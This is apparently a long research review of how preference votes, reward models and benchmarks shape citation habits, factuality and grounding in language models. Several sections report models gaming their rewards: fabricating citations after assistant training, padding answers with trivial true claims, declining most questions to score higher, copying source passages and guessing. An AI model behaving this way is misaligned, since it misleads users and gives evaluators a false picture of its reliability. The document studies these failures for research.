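If people reward irrelevant citations because they can't or don't check them, researchers judging answers in their own field should vote differently. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting site for questions about scientific literature, and 102 researchers took part in its first phase. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyses 12,249 comparisons from the site and 169 from ResearchQA, whose annotators came from a pool of 31 people with PhD-level training. Both the researchers and the annotators had access to the cited sources.

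Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their diversity, which measures how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources. Citing one paper four times gives a diversity of 0, while citing four papers once each gives 2. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead in a feature grows by one standard deviation and the other features stay the same.

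| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | not measured | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

These researchers preferred a wider range of sources but fewer citations overall, which seems to contradict the Search Arena result, though some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Miroyan and colleagues describe their measure as the number of cited sources, which is closer to diversity than to a count of every citation in the text. If one answer cites four papers once each and another cites the same four papers three times each, their diversity is the same, so the analysis by Hou and colleagues predicts that researchers prefer the first answer. The number of cited sources would be four for both. Readers in both studies may therefore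 like several sources, with the researchers also disliking repetition.

Expertise could explain what remains, since people who write papers probably recognise padded citations. But length had no significant effect among the experts in SciArena and the largest effect of all among those in ResearchQA, so expertise alone doesn't produce consistent preferences.

Access to the sources is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Search Arena's voters could also have opened the web pages that its assistants cited. People who have access to sources may not read them, and Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the sources supported the claims. The largest citation penalty was for mismatches, such as a citation numbered 7 when the reference list stops at 6, which a reader can spot without opening a source. Penalising such mismatches is sensible, but it does not test whether a source supports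 a claim.

The task seems the most likely explanation. In SciArena, both models receive the same 30 retrieved passages, so an extra citation can't mean that one model searched better. The site also strips out formatting such as bullet points and bold text. In Search Arena, each assistant does its own searching, so more citations may mean that it found more useful material. All 169 comparisons in ResearchQA involve the same two models, so a preference for one model's general style could show up as a preference for its citation habits.

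The studies differ in expertise, access to sources and task, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one of these. An experiment could do so by showing the same answers to experts and non-experts, with and without the sources, but nobody appears to have run one.

Language models used as judges have even less opportunity to check sources than human raters do. Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four open models that had no access to the sources. On ResearchQA, the models did not show the researchers' strong preference against mismatched citations.

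The researchers then altered the reference list of one answer in each pair but left its text alone. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Attaching the web addresses to the wrong titles lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges. A reader checking the answer would probably be more bothered by the wrong links than by a wrong year.

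### Whether training produces the signs

The fourth step has the least direct evidence. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open models from several stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. The models answered without retrieved documents, and Naboulsi counted their citations to works that do not exist.

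The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in models with only general pretraining to 56.7% in models trained further as assistants. Asking the assistants for citations made the rate much higher. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the increase.

Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It scored the assistants' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. An evaluator who counted citations without checking them would therefore reward the models that fabricated more.

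This fits the fourth step but doesn't prove it. Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most on questions where real citations exist but are obscure, because it is most tempting there, but the largest rise was not there. Assistants also learn to do what users ask, so a request for sources may lead them to supply something that looks like a source even if no rater rewarded fabrication. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that proof would require changing the reward during training.

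Ando and Harada did train on people's choices, but on a narrower task. They used DPO to teach five models which sentences people want cited. Agreement with people improved by 9% to 12% in three models and fell slightly in the other two. Votes about citations can therefore change a model's behaviour, but not reliably, even when the training targets it directly.

### Correcting the votes: F-DPO

If the votes are at fault, one remedy is to correct them before training. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, do this with a variant of DPO called F-DPO. Each answer gets a label h, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a false or invented claim. F-DPO then makes two changes. It swaps the chosen and rejected answers whenever annotators preferred a false answer to a factual one, and it adds a margin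 to every pair that contrasts a factual answer with a false one. The loss for a pair is:

loss = −log σ(β × (m − λ × Δh))

σ(z) is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and β has the same role as in ordinary DPO. m measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's, minus the same quantity for the starting model. Δh is the rejected answer's label minus the chosen answer's, and λ sets the size of the margin. If both answers are factual or both are false, Δh is 0 and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

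Chaduvula and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about the capital of Australia. Annotators may prefer a confident sentence that names Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the plain answer "Canberra". F-DPO handles the pair as follows:

1. Label. The chosen answer (Sydney) has h = 1 and the rejected answer (Canberra) has h = 0, so Δh = 0 − 1 = −1.
2. Flip. Because Δh is negative, the answers trade places. Canberra is now the chosen answer, and Δh = 1 − 0 = 1.
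3. Add the margin. At the start of training the model has not moved, so m = 0. With λ at 100, the value that the researchers recommend, and β at 0.1 (invented here), the loss is −log σ(−10), or about 10. Ordinary DPO on the flipped pair would have a loss of −log σ(0), or about 0.69.

The margin mainly affects how long the model keeps learning from the pair. Suppose training has raised m to 30. Ordinary DPO then pushes at about 5% of its maximum strength, while F-DPO still pushes at more than 99%, because m is far short of 100. Without the flip, ordinary DPO would have pushed the model towards Sydney throughout.

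Chaduvula and colleagues started with Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, and used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers. They also had a language model write false versions of correct answers, then trained seven open models on a balanced set of 45,000 pairs. The table shows the share of answers judged to have noticeable factual errors for four of the models, on questions kept out of training.

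| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO increased errors in five of the seven models, which gives some support to the fourth step. But the researchers had added synthetic errors and rebalanced the pairs, so the data no longer had the mix that ordinary votes would produce. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO in all seven models, although Gemma-2-2B still made more errors after F-DPO than before either kind of training.

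A further test measured the effects of the flip and the margin separately. For Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary DPO with flipped labels reduced errors from 8.0% to 3.6%, and the margin alone reduced them to 3.2%. For Qwen3-8B, the flip reduced errors only from 30.2% to 28.0%, while the margin alone reduced them to 15.0%. This suggests that bad votes are only part of the problem, since correcting them left most of Qwen3-8B's errors in place. The margin reduces errors further because it makes a factual difference count for more than any other reason for preferring an answer.

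The models did not have to become less helpful to become more factual. On the researchers' own test questions, helpfulness scores rose in all seven models. On AlpacaEval, a public set of 805 requests, most helpfulness scores hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 8.21 to 8.00 out of 10. But the improvement in factuality mostly disappeared on AlpacaEval, where the models made few errors to begin with. Qwen3-8B's error rate there rose from 1.7% to 3.0% after F-DPO.

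GPT-4o-mini labelled the training data and also graded the results, so F-DPO may partly have trained the models to score well with GPT-4o-mini. However, GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample (r = 0.8).

A larger limitation here is that F-DPO addresses factuality, not grounding. The labelling judge is given a question and an answer but no source document, so it might pass the confident yes about the battery. Under its instructions, vague or incomplete answers also count as hallucinated, so it could mark down the partial answer about the warranty for not settling whether the battery is covered. F-DPO would then train the model away from that answer.

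### Reward models built for grounded answers

The labeller has to see the source to correct votes about grounding. Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues built preference pairs this way in *RAGferee* (2025), using a public collection of search questions. Several open models answered each question from retrieved documents. Another model then judged whether each answer addressed the question, whether the documents supported it, and whether it abstained when it should.

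The researchers used fixed rules to turn these judgments into pairs of chosen and rejected replies. If the documents contained an answer, the chosen reply had to address the question and be supported by the documents, while the rejected reply did not meet one of those requirements. If the documents contained no answer, the chosen reply said so and the rejected reply attempted one. Polish and confidence were not criteria. For the battery question, the chosen reply would be "The document does not mention batteries" and the rejected reply would be the confident yes. The researchers also balanced how often each model's replies appeared as chosen and as rejected, so that a reward model could not succeed by recognising one model's style.

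Coman and colleagues trained reward models on 4,000 such pairs and tested them on ContextualJudgeBench, which has 2,000 pairs of responses to question-answering or summarization tasks with a supplied context. Their best model gave the better response the higher score 75.2% of the time, compared with 59.7% for the best general reward model of the same type, which was trained on 80,000 pairs. General reward models did especially badly when the right response was to abstain.

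When the researchers built the pairs without the label for whether the documents supported an answer, the reward model's accuracy fell to between 52.3% and 56.9%. This is good evidence for the measurement view, because the procedure was the same and the answers were similar, but the model did much better when the labels took the source into account.

The improvement was not uniform. General reward models were better at recognising which of two summaries was more complete, and they scored higher on another test, RAG-RewardBench (67.3% to 74.1%, against 59.2% to 63.1%). Coman and colleagues argue that RAG-RewardBench mostly measures general preferences. When they removed its documents, the general models' scores fell by only about four points. This makes their explanation plausible, but it also shows how easily a test meant to measure whether answers are grounded can measure style instead.

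Researchers have since applied the same approach to specialised fields. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trains reward models for legal questions, where an assistant may have to work from both relevant and distracting material.

RAGferee shows that developers can measure preference better, but it does not show what happens when they train on the result, because Coman and colleagues did not use their reward models to train an assistant. Naseem, Xu and colleagues (2024) had already taken that step in *A Grounded Preference Model for LLM Alignment*. They made most of their preference pairs from existing datasets that record whether one sentence follows from another. For example, given "The warranty covers the device for 24 months", such a dataset might mark "The device has a two-year warranty" as following and "The battery has a two-year warranty" as not following.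 The first then becomes the chosen response and the second the rejected one. The researchers added synthetic pairs, including some in which a stronger model's answer was chosen over a weaker model's.

They then used RLHF to train three versions of Mistral-7B, each with a different reward model. The first reward model was trained on their own grounded pairs, the second was trained on ordinary helpfulness votes, and the third measured only faithfulness to the document. GPT-4 compared the three versions' answers to 300 questions for correctness and helpfulness, and the version that used the first reward model beat each of the others by 7% to 9%.

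The examples show how the other two versions failed. When a user asked for the water temperature at the mouth of an English river, the version trained for helpfulness answered "15 degrees Celsius", while the version trained on grounded pairs correctly replied that the document did not provide it. When another user asked how the sperm whale got its name, the version trained only for faithfulness repeated the animal's size from the document and never explained the name, much as Bing Chat had copied accurate sentences about the wrong kind of evolution.

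This result comes from one small model, with GPT-4 as the only judge. Naseem and colleagues also report that the reward model sometimes weighted faithfulness so heavily that it failed to account for whether a response adequately answered the question.

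## The view that better rewards remove the conflict

When Naseem and colleagues rewarded faithfulness alone, their model answered a question about the sperm whale's name by giving the whale's size. On the third view, this happened because the reward gave no credit for answering the question, so it isn't evidence of a conflict between grounding and helpfulness. Training improves what the reward measures and can damage what it leaves out. If developers also reward the missing qualities, a model should be able to become more grounded and more helpful at once. RESET was an early step, but it scored each answer for either faithfulness or instruction following, never both. Most later attempts reward factuality rather than grounding, so their results apply only partly to answers based on supplied documents.

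### How models game a factuality reward

A model can raise its factual precision without becoming more reliable, most easily by writing less. It can also change the subject or retreat to generalities. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked who Leon Wildes is. The model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and listed many correct facts about immigration law. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) found that training on precision encouraged statements that were true but trivial. For example, telling the device's owner that "warranties usually last for a limited time" would be safe but useless.

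The extreme case is refusing to answer. KnowRL, a method for training models on short factual questions, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average. That is less than 1 whenever p is below two thirds, so a model that would be right 60% of the time scores higher on average by declining. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the released KnowRL model on 500 questions. Its accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% on the developers' measure, which excludes declined questions. But the model declined 93% of the questions, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

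### Adding relevance to the reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, most of them at Meta, released the first version of their work in August 2025. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason at length before answering open factual questions, with no supplied documents. To count claims, they used VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims as FActScore does and checks each one against web search results. The reward for an answer in the right format is:

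reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × w

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. w is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one written by the starting model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ weight the last two terms. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. As Amatya and colleagues point out, the added 1 also favours detail. If every claim is correct, an answer scores 0.50 on this term with one claim, 0.91 with ten and 0.98 with fifty. The logarithm in the second term rewards detail directly, but each extra claim adds less than the one before. Only the third term depends on whether the answer addresses the question.

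The researchers compared this reward with two simpler methods. For SFT, the model wrote ten answers to each question and then trained on the one with the highest precision. For DPO, they paired answers that differed widely in precision but by no more than about 10% in length. More precise answers tend to be shorter, so without the length limit the model could have learned just to write less. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answers to the starting model's.

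| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO: precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
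| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

SFT improved precision but lost a quarter of the detail. DPO recovered the detail and improved precision further, but its win rate fell to 37.8%. The DPO training pairs ranked answers by precision alone, so they did not reward relevance.

The main model used GRPO with the precision and relevance reward terms. Its precision was 23.1 points higher than the starting model's, and its answers contained 23% more supported claims. Compared with rewarding precision alone, adding relevance lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 10.9 points. This comparison strongly supports the third view because only the reward changed, not the training method.

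Rewarding precision and detail without relevance produced the model with the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate, as judged by GPT-4o. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that this model had padded its answers with true general statements. A developer who tracked only precision and detail would have picked it.

A large weight on detail causes trouble even when the reward includes relevance, because adding claims can raise the reward more than winning the comparison does. With λ at 0.1 and natural logarithms, going from 10 supported claims to 40 adds 0.13 to the reward, while winning the comparison adds 0.1. With λ at 0.01, the same 30 extra claims add 0.013.

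The win rate of 54.4% is better evidence that helpfulness did not fall than that it rose. The rate was 65.2% on one set of questions and 59.8% on another, but between 47.1% and 52.8% on the other four.

Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce the gains, but they ran only about a tenth of the original training and updated a small add-on rather than the whole model. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on general requests, but the number of supported claims fell. They say these results show the limits of the shorter training and do not test the full method.

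They also found that the reward still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, because the relevance term was small compared with the precision term. However, for every method they tested that produced long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained such claims, so this reward was not clearly worse than the others.

### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues took a different approach and removed partial credit. They took real requests that people had sent to chat assistants, kept those that called for checkable facts, and stored up to ten relevant web pages for each. Training with GRPO then repeats these steps:

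1. The model writes several answers to a request.
2. A search program finds the eight stored passages that best match each answer.
3. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer alongside those passages and looks for contradictions.
4. The answer gets a reward of 1 if there are none and 0 if there is at least one.

An answer with 19 true claims and one contradicted claim therefore scores the same as an answer that is wrong throughout. Adding true but irrelevant facts does not raise the score, since only removing or correcting the false claim can change it.

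The obvious weakness is that "I don't know" contradicts nothing and so earns the full reward of 1. The penalty for drifting from the starting model has to prevent the model from saying it every time. The ideal solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the starting probability of every answer with a reward of 1 by the same factor, so these answers keep their relative proportions. When β, the weight on the penalty, is small, answers with a reward of 0 almost disappear, which leaves the starting model with its contradicted answers filtered out.

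Even this ideal solution shortens answers somewhat. As an invented example, suppose 80% of the starting model's answers are detailed and 20% are brief, and that 25% of the detailed answers and 90% of the brief ones pass the check. Of all the original answers, 20% are then detailed and pass, and 18% are brief and pass, so brief answers rise from 20% to 47% of what the model writes.

The strength of the penalty, β, mattered. In one test with β at 0.001, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers and its win rate fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The researchers used 0.003 for Qwen3-4B but 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, so developers would probably have to tune β for each model. They also stopped training if any general test score dropped by more than 10%, which protects helpfulness separately from the reward.

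When Qwen3-8B wrote biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Wrong claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0, and precision rose from 29% (8.8 ÷ 30.0) to 63% (8.6 ÷ 13.6). The researchers' precision figures are lower, at 23.8% and 54.2%, probably because they average each biography's precision instead of pooling all the claims. The reader loses almost no correct information, although more than a third of the remaining claims are still wrong.

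The next table compares rewards for Qwen3-8B. The figures for wrong claims are averages over two sets of long answers, and the AlpacaEval win rates include a correction for length.

| Reward | Wrong claims | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| Rating by an LLM judge | 65.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 53.9% |

Without the length correction, the win rate with the all-or-nothing reward also barely changed (59.4% before and 59.3% after), even though the answers were shorter.

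The VeriScore row may not be a fair test of the reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues designed. Chen, Asai and colleagues do not mention a relevance term when they describe the reward they tested, so it may be closer to the precision-only version, which also had a low win rate.

On short questions, the trained model learned to say when it did not know. When allowed to abstain, it did so on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of facts about mostly obscure subjects. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, though it gave slightly fewer correct answers overall. When it had to guess, it was right about as often as before training (20.6% compared with 20.2%), so it had not forgotten the facts.

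### A checklist of facts to include

Neither of these rewards checks whether an answer omits something important. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with a "dual-fact" method that rewards both coverage and truth. Before training, the starting model answers each question eight times. Another model verifies the claims against Wikipedia, and the supported ones, minus duplicates and trivia, become a checklist for that question. The reward has three main parts:

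- Recall is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly.
- Precision is the share of the checklist facts it addresses that it gets right.
- Truthfulness is the average score that a small reward model gives to all the answer's claims, including those not on the checklist.

For example, if an answer states six of ten checklist facts correctly, contradicts one and omits three, its recall is 0.60 and its precision is 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86. The full reward also includes small terms for general quality, length and format.

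Li and colleagues varied the weights for Qwen2.5-14B. The results below are for Factory, a set of difficult questions on which about 31% of the starting model's claims were correct.

| Recall weight | Precision weight | Truthfulness weight | Correct claims | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 26.6% | 81.5% |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 25.8% | 79.3% |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 35.0% | 65.5% |
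| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 43.5% | 22.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 49.2% | 15.3% |

The third row, which the researchers chose, beats the starting model on both measures. The other rows suggest much more of a conflict, because the settings with the most accurate answers have the lowest win rates. The win rate drops sharply when the weight on recall reaches zero, which suggests that the judge was penalising missing content. A better reward can therefore improve both measures, but a developer who wants still more accuracy may have to accept a lower win rate.

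*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) develops the idea for long answers. It combines a grounding reward with a list of points that a good answer to the particular question should cover. The points are drawn from a reference or context document when there is one.

### Whether LLM judges share raters' tastes

Language models judged the answers behind all of these win rates. If those models favour length, detail and confidence, as hurried people do, a stable win rate may show only that the answers still look good.

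Some evidence supports this objection. Chen, Asai and colleagues gave an LLM judge an answer with a factual error and then a corrected version, which scored only 0.1 points higher on a ten-point scale. When they trained a model on the judge's ratings, it made more wrong claims than before. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a small Llama model as the judge during training and GPT-4o for the final test. Using two judges guards against biases specific to one of them, but not against biases they share.

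A preference for longer answers can't explain the all-or-nothing result, because those answers became shorter without losing more often. But it could explain part of the gains that Li and colleagues report. After they trained an assistant version of Qwen2.5-14B with their reward, it won 97.6% of comparisons with the original model on one set of questions. In the example they analyse, the trained model's answer was much longer than the original's, although it also had fewer visible errors.

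Claims that factuality training preserves helpfulness have also been hard to reproduce. Lin and colleagues reported that FLAME, their factuality training method, had a win rate of 51.2% against ordinary preference training. When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt both methods, FLAME again improved factuality, but its win rate was only 37.7%. They had to use substitute reward models and a newer judge, so the cause of the lower win rate is unclear.

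Human checks support the factuality scores more than the win rates. Two researchers on that team labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. Its precision scores are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had no human validation for their win rates and cite its cost, about $4 per answer for the factual checks alone.

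### Rewards for answers based on supplied documents

Checking answers against the user's document instead of the web isn't enough to turn a factuality reward into a grounding reward. The all-or-nothing reward would still give full marks to the confident yes about the battery, because the warranty doesn't contradict it. VeriScore's approach would transfer better, since it gives credit only for claims that a source supports. The checklist method would need the most change. Li and colleagues tested it only on questions without documents, and its checklist contains only facts the model already knows, which would not include the terms of one owner's warranty.

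*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to train directly for grounding, using passages that contradict common knowledge. In one example, the passage describes the English footballer Bobby Moore as an American and Željko Komšić as the president of the United States. The question is who leads the country of which Moore is a citizen. The chosen answer is Komšić, based on the passage, and the rejected answer is Charles III, based on memory.

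On single-fact questions of this kind, DPO raised the rate at which Qwen2-7B followed the passage from 24.0% to 74.3%. SFT, which trained the model to imitate the chosen answers, reached only 24.8%, so the comparison with a rejected answer seems to have been essential. Scores on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA changed little, which suggests that the models could still use their own knowledge without a passage.

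Bi and colleagues did not test whether people or judges liked the answers. Every passage they used also contained an answer, so the training could not teach a model what to do when the source lacks one, as when a user asks about a battery that the warranty doesn't mention.

*GRACE* (2026) tests the reward's effect more directly. The researchers trained Qwen3 models to reason over supplied material, first rewarding only correct final answers. In the smallest model, this improved accuracy but lowered the faithfulness of the reasoning steps from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps raised faithfulness to 74.6. In the 4B and 8B models, the added reward improved both accuracy and faithfulness. These results support the third view for tasks with supplied documents, although accuracy is only one part of helpfulness.

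Small details of a reward can still produce strange behaviour. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer support agent whose reward combined the precision and coverage of its claims. In early runs, the agent nearly stopped consulting the company's knowledge base. The developers added a bonus of 0.2 × p × q, where p is the answer's precision and q is the share of relevant sections that the agent looked up. The bonus increased the use of relevant sections and modestly reduced hallucinations, but doubling it raised the hallucination rate to 30.7%.

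A model can also game the reward by copying from the passages it is given. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for the share of their sentences that the passages supported. On one set of questions, training raised the share of copied text in Qwen3.5-9B's answers from 39% to 73% and shortened them from 74 words to 14. Its reward rose nearly to the maximum, but its answers contained only 27.6% of the expected short answers, down from 45.5%.

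Their alternative, authored-sentence credit, scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns nothing if at least half of its words come from copied runs of five words or more, or if the question alone would be enough to support it. "The song was released" fails in this way when the question is about a song. For other sentences, a checker estimates the probability p that the passages support them, and the credit is:

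credit = 1 − ln p ÷ ln 0.5, or 0 if p is 0.5 or less

A sentence with p = 0.75 gets a credit of 0.58, and one with p = 1 gets a credit of 1. GRPO normally gives every sentence the training signal of the whole answer, so it can reinforce a copied sentence that appears alongside good ones. This method instead compares each sentence's credit with the credits of all sentences across the sampled answers.

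The table gives averages for Qwen3.5-9B over five sets of questions. Both alternatives to the new method started from the reward for supported sentences. One used a drift penalty and the other a copying penalty.

| Training | Copied text | Words per answer | Questions declined | Supported sentences in its own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 97 | 5% | 2.17 |
| Drift penalty | 27% | 83 | 23% | 2.03 |
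| Copying penalty | 6% | 29 | 80% | 1.22 |
| Authored-sentence credit | 22% | 109 | 0.2% | 3.04 |

Each penalty blocked one shortcut but led to another. Across four models, two LLM judges rated answers from models trained with authored-sentence credit about equal to the starting models' answers (win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%). The drift penalty version won only about 43% of the time.

Pham and colleagues also had two people compare answers without knowing which method had produced each one. These annotators preferred the new method's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the starting model's in 12, and rated the rest as ties. If there were no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight, so the result is better evidence that quality held up than that it improved. The annotators were also unlike hurried users, since they had graduate-level training and were told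 to check claims against the passages and weigh errors heavily.

The new method did worse when the passages did not contain the answer. The method gives no credit for declining, so the trained models answered most of the questions that the starting models had rightly declined. When an LLM judge compared the trained and starting models' responses to such questions, the trained models won only 32.3% of the time.

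## Is a hedged or partial answer less helpful?

A method that discourages declining, such as authored-sentence credit, is a problem only if declining would have served the user better, and many people who compare answers seem to think it wouldn't. If they are right, every abstention trained into an assistant makes it somewhat less helpful, as the first view implies. Otherwise, their preference for confident and complete answers is a mistake that better measurement could correct. Which is true depends largely on how much an error would harm the reader and on whether a hedge gives the reader any information.

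### Why scoring can favour guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute such errors partly to how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

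Suppose two models correctly answer the same 70 of 100 questions. On the other 30, one responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets six right. The guessing model scores 76 and the abstaining model 70, although the guessing model gave 24 wrong answers. With a penalty of one point for each error, the guessing model's score would drop to 52.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

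Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and set the penalty for an error at t ÷ (1 − t), with an abstention still worth 0:

average score of an answer = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive when the model's confidence, p, is above the threshold, t, and negative when p is below it. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 (the paper gives 2, which doesn't match its formula), so a guess at 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

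| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Guess at 60% confidence | Guess at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Subtracting 1 from each of KnowRL's payoffs turns its reward into this same rule, with a penalty of 2.

The penalty represents the harm an error does the reader, relative to the benefit of a right answer. If the owner of the device is only curious about the battery, a wrong yes does little harm. If the owner is about to turn down a cheap repair because they expect the warranty to pay, a wrong yes could cost far more than a right answer would save. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty varies with the problem and the user, so they propose stating a threshold in the instructions for each test question. A single model could then do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily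 it answers. In a later version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again argue that accuracy-based tests reward unwarranted guessing.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a response can be something other than right, wrong or "I don't know". They describe the goal as the most useful response in which the model's confidence meets a threshold, t. Suppose a model is 60% sure that "device" in a warranty includes the battery and almost certain that the term is 24 months. If t is 50%, it may say that the battery is covered. If t is 75%, the best response is a partial answer that gives the term and says the warranty is unclear about the battery. On this account, a partial answer is more helpful whenever errors are serious enough.

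However, the threshold rule depends on how likely an answer is to be correct, not on whether the sources support it. A model that was 95% sure the battery was covered would give a confident yes under a 90% threshold, even though the warranty doesn't settle the matter. Supplying documents doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. If a search finds nothing useful, the usual scoring still favors guessing over abstaining.

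Zhang and colleagues tested 39 models on their paired passages, telling each to rely only on the passage and to say "I don't know" if the answer wasn't there. Even so, 35 of the models were substantially more likely to answer an unanswerable question than to decline an answerable one. Extended reasoning often increased this tendency to guess. Qwen3.6-27B answered 27.9% of the unanswerable questions without extended reasoning and 56.6% with it, although the rate for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B fell from 32.1% to 17.3%.

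Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training with automatically checked answers may be responsible, because it often treats an appropriate abstention as an error. Some of the unsupported answers were correct because the models had learned the facts in training, and a user who only wanted a correct answer would have found them helpful.

### Reward models and hedged answers

Benchmarks are only one source of the incentive. Reward models supply another if they score a hedge as a fault, and Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them for this. One was at the top of a public leaderboard for reward models. The researchers took questions with known answers and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some of the replies. They argue that an unbiased reward model that is capable of the task should rank the replies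 in this order:

1. a correct answer, stated directly
2. a correct answer with a hedge
3. a wrong answer with a hedge
4. a wrong answer, stated directly

For a question about the capital of Australia, the answers should rank, from best to worst, as a direct "Canberra", a hesitant "Canberra", a hesitant "Sydney" and a direct "Sydney". Hedging may lower the score of a correct answer, but it should never put a correct answer below a wrong one, and it should raise the score of a wrong answer.

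All five reward models significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong answers, when the hedged ones should have ranked higher. Their accuracy at choosing a correct answer over a wrong one also dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. An assistant trained against such a reward model would learn to stop hedging, whether or not its answer was correct.

Fein and colleagues found a preference for directness both on the questions where each reward model ranked the unhedged answers correctly and on those where it did not, so ignorance of the answer doesn't explain the preference. Such ignorance could have been a defense of the reward models, because a judge who doesn't know the answer can reasonably treat hesitation as a bad sign if people who hedge are wrong more often.

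They then removed much of the bias without retraining. A reward model turns each reply into a list of numbers before it computes a score. The researchers averaged these numbers separately for hedged replies and for direct replies with identical content, and treated the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. Before scoring a new reply, they subtracted the part of its numbers along that direction.

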